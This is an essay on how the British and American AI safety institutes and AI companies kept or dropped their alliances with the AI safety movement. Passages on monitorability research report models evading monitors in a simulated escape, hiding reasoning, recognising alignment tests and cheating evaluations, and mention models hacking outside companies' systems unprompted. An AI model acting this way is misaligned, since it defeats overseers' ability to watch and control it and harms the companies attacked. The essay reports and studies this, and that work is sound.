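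The AI Security Institute's stated mission used to be to prevent surprises. It now aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. In July 2025 a junior minister's answer to Parliament, Clark (2025), *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, described this as what the institute "was set up" to do, which is slightly inaccurate because the mission has changed. The new mission does not mention crime or hostile states, and it is broad enough to include loss of control.

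In 2023 the government said the institute would house the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI, and the institute has also kept that promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine of the institute's staff in the secretariat, alongside colleagues from Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

The strongest evidence is the institute's research on monitoring. Developers cannot guarantee that an AI agent will behave as they intend, so they often have a second model read the agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that such a monitor can catch it misbehaving. The institute warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to erode. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), based on tests of unreleased models,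 that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. In 96 per cent of cases, one model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour in such tests harder to trust. The institute wrote that "Alignment is not solved".

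This is research on loss of control as the safety agenda uses the term, and the institute published it 22 months after Kyle's announcement. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, raised the same concern in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", a possibility the founding paper had suggested tracking. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027.

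### Who lost an ally

On this evidence, the British institute remained an ally of the safety agenda. Kyle's promise that the work would not change was roughly true for catastrophic risk and false for bias. Those who had believed what Sunak said about social harms lost an ally. The government betrayed them, in Callon's sense; they did not leave the institute. Like the disabled people's organisations in Athens, they found that a ministry had changed the project without them.

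Alongside catastrophic harms, the renamed institute still studied some social ones. It kept a Human Influence team and published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 it released a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Manipulation and impersonation are social harms, but officials can also describe them as tools for fraudsters and hostile states. A biased benefits system is much harder to describe that way, which may be why the institute dropped its work on bias but kept its work on persuasion.

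Perhaps the new name protected the work on loss of control. "Safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, where the American institute would soon lose it too, and "security" gave the British researchers natural supporters in the Home Office, the armed forces and the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director later in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But neither Kyle nor Hogarth cited protection as a reason for the change, and the work might have survived under the old name. By 2026 ministers had a more pressing reason to value the work. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months, and that several AI agents had taken serious actions their operators never intended. The new name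 also did not protect the institute from the White House, which in September 2026 asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

The ally in this case was the government, since the institute is part of a government department and cannot choose its own remit. The institute's staff are closer to the safety agenda than any minister is. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Bengio sits on its advisory board, and Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became vice-chair in September 2026. Their presence probably explains much of the continuity, since Kyle's brief paragraph about the models themselves would have had little effect without people who wanted to act on it. But ministers still decide what the institute works on. Sunak's government made the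 original promise, and two Labour prime ministers have since inherited it. Kyle removed bias from the institute's work with an announcement, and a later minister could remove research on loss of control in the same way.

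## The US institute: renamed twice and drawn towards the White House

In Britain, the institute's work on catastrophic risk survived a change of governing party. The American institute was more vulnerable because it had grown out of an executive order by President Joe Biden, an instruction to federal agencies that the next president could cancel. Congress had passed no law to protect the institute.

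### Two testing agreements and a change of president

The institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with companies but does not regulate them. The institute was to test models, write safety standards and work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised Biden on economic policy.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart soon tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the two governments' first joint evaluation according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. They examined the model's skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Skill in AI development is relevant to loss of control because AI could help build its own successors. National security was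 already a large part of the institute's work. That November, it formed a taskforce with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security to test models for dangers in their fields.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. This ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February. The American delegation went to that month's Paris summit without any of the institute's staff, and news reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute was more exposed to these cuts than most of NIST because it was barely a year old and nearly all its staff were recent hires. It lost other staff besides Kelly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House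 pivots toward safety* recalls an expectation at the time that the institute would turn from AI safety to speeding up AI.

### The task list of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd, because the institute had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone. He also said that CAISI would make sure AI systems met "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

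| Subject | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Tests of the most advanced models | Kept, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, plus help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| The science of AI safety | One of three broad goals | Not listed |
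| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Rivals' AI systems | Not listed | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of standards |

CAISI kept the part of the old job that deals with misuse. Its new list names the weapons but omits loss of control. The nearest item is a search for "covert, malicious behavior", but it covers only the systems of America's adversaries, so it would miss an American model that deceived its own operators. CAISI was also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This focus fits poorly with the safety agenda, which exists largely to prevent a kind of harm before it is ever demonstrated, though it sounds sensible for a small body with little money.

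The clearest reversal was in the institute's work with other countries. In November 2024 it gathered its counterparts from several countries in San Francisco to agree on common methods. Seven months later, Lutnick gave it the job of protecting American technology from other governments' rules. CAISI could still share methods with foreign testers, but they now had reason to wonder whether it was speaking as a scientific colleague or for American companies.

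Some supporters of AI safety were still relieved. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson worried about whether it would have enough money and authority.

The work on chemical risk supports Carson. In February 2025, the month Kelly left, the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, and government officials chose chemistry as the first subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, which came out in October 2026. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a given substance. Scale tested about thirty leading models,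 which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored 67 per cent. The models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and then answered it anyway. So the government's interest in chemical weapons lasted through a change of president and the institute's two changes of name. But Scale published these findings, and Meta, which also develops AI models, had bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

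### A director for four days

For most of its first year under the new name, CAISI tested models and published some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its troubles with the White House began in the spring of 2026.

In April, Collin Burns became director. He was an unusually strong appointment for the safety agenda. He had been lead author of the OpenAI Superalignment team's paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and had since worked at Anthropic. He was reportedly pushed out after four days. His time at Anthropic may have counted against him, since the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk less than two months earlier, but this is a guess from the timing. Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

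At about the same time, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when the Commerce official described it to the news site The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises that account.

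CAISI nevertheless gained access to more models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's plan for AI. CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under Biden. Axios called the new interest in oversight a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. In his statement on the agreements, Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI.

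### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It opens by praising the removal of constraints on AI developers, then concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

Under the order, the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency first develop a secret set of tests for models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, the government asks the developers for access to those models up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Companies take part voluntarily, and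 the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

Much of this resembled what CAISI was already doing, and some officials thought the president had given its work to a new group. CAISI kept a role in the testing framework but no longer led it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would add some delay but give the government a second opinion without publishing secrets.

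Officials finalized the tests by early August. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House did not immediately explain how it would measure hacking ability or report the results, and in early November The Information reported that it was still refusing to release details of the framework.

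Tests of this kind measure how well a model can hack when asked to. In the breaches that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, models attacked outside companies without being asked to, and a test of skill alone would not reveal that tendency. By then, the risk of losing control of a model had also become demonstrable in the sense that Lutnick's task list required, so CAISI could have taken it up without changing its remit.

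### Secret results and withdrawn models

A week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing and share its results within the government.

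CAISI could have published its general findings, as the British institute does, while keeping its test questions and dangerous details secret. There is a reasonable case for withholding those. A detailed account of how a model helped to plan a cyber-attack could help an attacker. Test questions lose their value once they circulate, because developers may train models on them, which is why Scale kept its chemistry questions private.

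Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He accepted the NSA's role and the need to protect sensitive systems, but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", because American researchers built on its work and it had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd, one of CAISI's strongest supporters in Congress, valued it mainly for its help in competing with China. His reasons had little to do with loss of control, and he defended CAISI in the terms that had worried Karnofsky.

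CAISI seems to have kept publishing on China. The institute's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The model was released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction, so the assessment must also have appeared after the instruction. One exception is thin evidence of a policy, but a government that publishes the faults of Chinese models and not those of American ones is using its testers to compete. Such a policy would not help an American hospital choose between two American models.

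The Commerce Department then went well beyond testing. On 12 June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the general release of Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and a publicly available chatbot has foreign users. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result amounted to licensing in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

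Early supporters of the agenda had wanted governments to have this power to keep a dangerous model off the market, but the Biden administration had never used it. The power belongs to the department's export officials, not its testers. Because CAISI was no longer publishing its reviews of American models, outsiders had no official test results to help them judge whether Anthropic's models were too dangerous on 12 June or safe enough 19 days later. They also could not easily rule out that the administration was punishing a company it had quarrelled with since February, though the request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, is some evidence against that.

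### Super Intelligence

The institute's second renaming, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), resulted almost entirely from a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST last changed its general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following afternoon, and Reuters was using the institute's new name by 12 October, so NIST probably renamed the institute on 30 September or within days of that.

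Trump thought "super" more accurate than "artificial", and called people who kept using the old term "the enemy". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's view that he wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. The legal meaning did not change, because the order defines Super Intelligence by citing the existing definition of artificial intelligence in American law, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

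CAISSI's six official tasks are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This renaming is therefore much weaker evidence of a change of purpose than the first, which came with a new list of tasks. But it makes the debate's vocabulary harder to follow. In the safety agenda, superintelligence means a machine that outperforms people at almost everything and might escape their control. The institute was set up to guard against such dangers, and its new name suggests that its job is to help create superintelligence.

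### Answering to the White House

By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

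According to the Associated Press story, which ABC News carried on 8 November, Fall had resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was standing in as director. CAISSI had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although nearly all the companies it tests are American and worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Critics feared that officials close to the president might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being close to Trump could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money.

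If testers still belong to NIST on paper but informally take instructions from the White House, NIST and the White House can each deny having decided what to suppress. When a department formally transfers an office, Congress can see who is responsible and question them. Nobody has identified a finding that was altered by the White House, so this remains a risk, but publication has already halted.

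### Abandonment or takeover

One reading of this history is that the US government abandoned the safety agenda. It cancelled the order that led to the institute, removed safety from the institute's name and tasks, and told it to oppose foreign regulation. The government then removed a director who had worked on the agenda's central problem and stopped the institute from making its findings public.

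On another reading, the government is interested in dangerous models and has taken up model testing more forcefully than before, for its own purposes. The Biden administration had agreements with two developers and no way to hold back a release. Under Trump, the government has agreements with five developers and has taken two leading models off the market, and its largest intelligence agency runs a secret test for hacking ability. In September 2026 the government asked companies to withhold new American models from the British testers so that it could examine them first.

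The second reading explains more of what happened in 2026. If officials had only wanted to end safety testing, they could easily have closed the $10 million office in 2025. Instead they kept it, then competed for control of it after Mythos showed what a model could do to computer systems. For people worried about misuse by hackers and terrorists, the state is arguably a stronger ally than it was in 2024, but they can no longer inspect its work.

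People worried about loss of control lost more. Their concern is missing from the official tasks and the hacking tests, and now appears mostly in small pieces of research, such as a CAISI article on models that cheat in evaluations. They also relied on the publication of independent findings, which were among the few things that could change minds outside Washington, because companies and governments have reasons to play down the danger from their own models.

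Whether this is a betrayal in Callon's sense depends on who had accepted the role. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, accepted it for the United States, but Trump never did, and he had campaigned against the executive order behind it. The closest parallel at St Brieuc is the fishermen who ignored what their delegates had agreed. After the election, the American government openly disowned Raimondo, its former spokesperson, and later readopted the parts of her programme that served national security.

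The British and American governments both replaced "safety" with words that ministers found easier to defend, and both kept the tests for weapons and hacking, but their institutes' work then differed greatly. Britain's institute still studies loss of control and publishes results unwelcome to the companies it tests, and its directors can openly warn the prime minister. The American institute, CAISSI, has no permanent director and has largely fallen silent. But only the American government has shown that it can take a leading model off the market, and British testers have access to American models only as long as the companies, and in practice the White House, allow it.

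## Who recruited whom

Callon's rule of symmetry requires an analyst to ask the same questions about both sides of these alliances. The safety movement can be seen as the recruiter, in the place of Callon's three researchers, with the companies and governments as allies it won and partly lost. But the companies also had reasons to recruit the movement. They needed money before they had products, scarce technical talent, and a reputation that set them apart from reckless rivals. People worried about AI risk gave them a good deal of all three.

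### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. That was $10 million a year, more than the whole AI safety field had spent in 2016 by Farquhar's estimate. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant and disclosed that OpenAI had approached it first to ask about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

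Open Philanthropy said it wanted the partnership more than the research it would fund. It was looking for organisations in industry that led the field, employed top researchers and were trying to build AI that would transform the world, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy expected that, if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that ties with a leading laboratory would make safety work more respectable and open up careers in it.

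Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did only safety research, $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth of the OpenAI grant (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

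The $30 million grant equalled 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised, which supports Hoffman. But pledges are not always paid in full, so the grant may have mattered more than that share suggests. OpenAI would very probably have survived without it, perhaps by turning to investors sooner.

The two sides were also hard to tell apart, so there may be no clear answer to who recruited whom. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two researchers at its grantee OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later the Amodeis co-founded Anthropic.

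### Money that cared

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, took up AI safety after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant in 2009. He then put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups, including AI companies that he hoped to steer towards safety. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him as wanting "to displace money that doesn't care". He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

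Safety-minded investors displace careless ones only if the company then turns the careless ones away. Otherwise, their money helps the company grow until much larger investors want a share. By early 2023, Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic. Safety-minded investors also gained little control from their stakes. Tallinn has said that his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind. At Anthropic, he gave up the chance of a board seat and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his concerns.

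Tallinn had doubts when he invested in Anthropic. He was glad that a safety-focused company would exist, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building the kind of models it built.

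### Sending people to the companies

The movement's most valuable contribution was probably people. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises readers on how to do good with their careers, has long listed AI companies among the places to consider. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024) describes some safety jobs there as probably among the most useful in the world, partly because they give access to models and computing power. But 80,000 Hours also warned that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and product design, probably bring dangerous systems closer. It advised readers to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress, with some exceptions.

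80,000 Hours was unconvinced by applicants who argue that somebody else will take a harmful job if they turn it down. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each good recruit adds to what they can do. If so, the charity's own advice gave the companies something money alone could not easily buy when it sent them able and committed readers.

The companies also had ways of keeping these recruits. 80,000 Hours mentions pay that rewards staying, which leads some staff to leave later than they think they should, and colleagues' gradual influence on a person's beliefs. These are devices of interessement, and here the companies controlled them. In a forum post about the revision, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version had made them more worried about such jobs, but they still thought some people should take them.

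Government recruited from the same pool. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this created a pipeline of talent into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a charity called the Alignment Research Center, and worked at the US institute under two presidents. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. He remained an adviser to the US institute but agreed to stay out of anything that concerned OpenAI and out of all model evaluations, which are the institute's central task.

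Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions critics who think AI companies hire former safety officials to influence regulation. One appointment is not enough to show that, but when staff move between government and AI companies, it is harder to say which side an expert is on.

### Did talk of extinction displace present harms?

Researchers in AI ethics have long complained that the safety movement did AI companies' advertising for them. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. The four replied that the letter's useful proposals were lost in "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency,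 accountability and exploited workers.

Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads the journalism team at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the charge most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares AI executives with the tobacco bosses of the 1950s, who met evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives found a better method, talking about harms that had not happened yet. His best evidence is the order of events. American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 listed proven harms and never the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves.

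The pause letter is poor evidence of a plan by executives. A charity that Tallinn had co-founded organised it, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded didn't sign. Kayser-Bril has better grounds for suspicion about Elon Musk, who signed the letter and launched a rival AI company the same year. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever made a secret agreement, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. They could have done this even if other people had invented the story and sincerely believed it.

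In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract the public, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People remained more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, though, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such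 drop in the third and largest experiment.

Kayser-Bril's complaint, however, is mainly about politicians, who, unlike readers, have to divide a budget between the problems they worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The British government's decision to drop its institute's work on bias while keeping the work on catastrophic risk comes closest to the displacement that critics describe. But ministers justified the decision by citing crime and national security, and said little about extinction.

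The advertising charge returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. His former colleague Evan Hubinger posted in support of him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But Hubinger had also written that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, a statement unlikely to attract investors. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, according to Fortune (2026), so he gained nothing if his warning raised their price.

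Alarm and investment may also have grown together for a simpler reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more powerful systems then gave people more to fear. Even sincere fear can help sell a product, and a company that benefits from it has little reason to correct the impression that its models are immensely powerful. The critics therefore have a stronger case about how companies used the warnings than about where the warnings came from.

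### Did safety advocates misuse companies and agencies?

Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction helped companies escape regulation. Advocates of faster development accuse the movement of almost the opposite. Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, complained that national security had served as a pretext for regulating AI. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 some of President Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the public face of "doomerism", a hostile name for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe.

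The best evidence for this accusation comes from the movement's own documents. Open Philanthropy listed influence over policy among the benefits it hoped to get from working with leading companies. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in Biden's executive order, and counted this as an argument for working at them. Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any model. So people who favoured restrictions did, without a mandate from voters, place money and staff where they could promote those restrictions.

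But Lutnick's complaint also depends on these people having misused their positions, and there is little evidence that they did. Open Philanthropy published its aims and its awkward personal ties at the time. Neither government institute had the power to restrict anything. It was Trump's administration that forced Anthropic's models off the market, though his allies now accuse Anthropic of wanting too much control. The movement also had no agreed plan for using the state, since Karnofsky himself was wary of early government involvement.

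The remaining complaint is that a few donors and their friends shaped how companies and officials understood a new technology, while people who disagreed had no comparable access. That would be a reasonable objection even if the donors and their friends were right about the danger.

### Did the movement's leaders give up too much for access?

The third accusation comes from people who share the movement's fears. Hoffman thought in 2017 that Open Philanthropy had lent OpenAI its reputation in exchange for a say in its decisions. Tallinn complained in 2023 that companies were concerned in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the concern. Coxon urged researchers at the companies to stop quietly carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions.

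The 2017 bargain is the best support for this accusation. Karnofsky's declared priorities as a director did not include slowing OpenAI down. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before it was published, which is a common courtesy among grant-makers but hardly encourages candour. Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders still cannot answer that question, because boards deliberate in private and directors usually cannot disclose the arguments they win.

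Christiano is the best counterexample to the idea that safety advocates abandon their agenda when they join an AI company. On the day he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the following year and 15 per cent over three years. He said his appointment did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on AI laboratories' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now".

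Access has clearly not silenced Christiano. But a company can tolerate a director who issues warnings, and may even look more responsible for having one, as Hoffman's argument about endorsement would predict. Christiano's own test is whether OpenAI does anything differently. It would be good evidence that access was worth the drawbacks if the safety committee made OpenAI stop a line of research and outsiders could confirm it. If Christiano keeps warning while the research continues, Hoffman's account of 2017 will also describe 2026 fairly well.

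### What follows for the word "defected"

Even if both sides were using each other, either could still defect. A landlord and a tenant use each other too, and a tenant who stops paying rent has still broken the lease. Callon's fishermen wanted catches and his researchers wanted results, but they still formed an alliance, and the Christmas raid was still a departure from it.

When each side was using the other, a disappointed hope is not enough to show defection, because each hoped for more than the other had agreed to give. Open Philanthropy asked for a board seat and got one; OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its four directors in 2018. OpenAI kept that bargain, whatever it did later. The exchange with the Superalignment team looks worse for OpenAI. The team's researchers delivered their part by bringing skill and credibility, but by their account they did not receive the computing power that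 OpenAI had used to attract them.

Symmetry also means asking whether the safety movement defected from the companies. Tallinn financed Anthropic, and then his charity asked it to stop training its strongest models for six months. To people inside the company, that could easily look like an ally changing sides. Yet nothing suggests that Tallinn or Coxon had agreed to support Anthropic whatever it did. OpenAI did seek such promises through agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it. An employee who signed one and then criticised the company would have defected in Callon's sense, though many people would think the employee was right.

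The word "defected" is safest when it refers to a particular promise, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause or OpenAI's pledge of computing power. Applied to a whole company, it suggests that the safety movement only lost an ally, when the movement had also helped build a competitor in the race it feared. Some of its members knew they were taking that risk. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because it was advancing the state of the art, and Tallinn had worried about proliferation even while funding it.

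## Whether the defections could have been foreseen

Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn knew that helping an AI company was risky, but that is different from predicting that a particular company would defect. The two are easy to confuse in 2026. An old remark counts as a genuine warning only if it is dated before the defection, specifies who would do what, and would have been wrong if the ally had stayed loyal.

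The last condition excludes most gloomy remarks. If a visitor to St Brieuc had said in 1974 that fishermen care about money, the remark would have fitted the Christmas raid, but it would also have fitted fishermen who spared the young scallops to get larger catches later. A few winters without dredging would have refuted a more specific prediction, that boats would dredge the reserve as soon as the scallops were big enough to sell.

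### Why old warnings look better than they were

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, naming a different one to each group. People who were told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than did people who were told nothing. Asking them to answer as if they didn't know the result made little difference.

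Hindsight also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to things they believed had happened.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accused Sam Altman of stealing a charity, and Altman said he felt that Musk had "abandoned us", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Each remembered the other as the one who had defected. Their emails from 2015 to 2019 are better evidence than their testimony, because nobody writing then knew how the relationship would turn out. But the emails became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, so both sides helped choose which ones were released.

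Warnings found in hindsight are also subject to selection bias. People looking for them start with the organisations that defected, find the critics who doubted them, and rarely quote critics who doubted organisations that stayed loyal.

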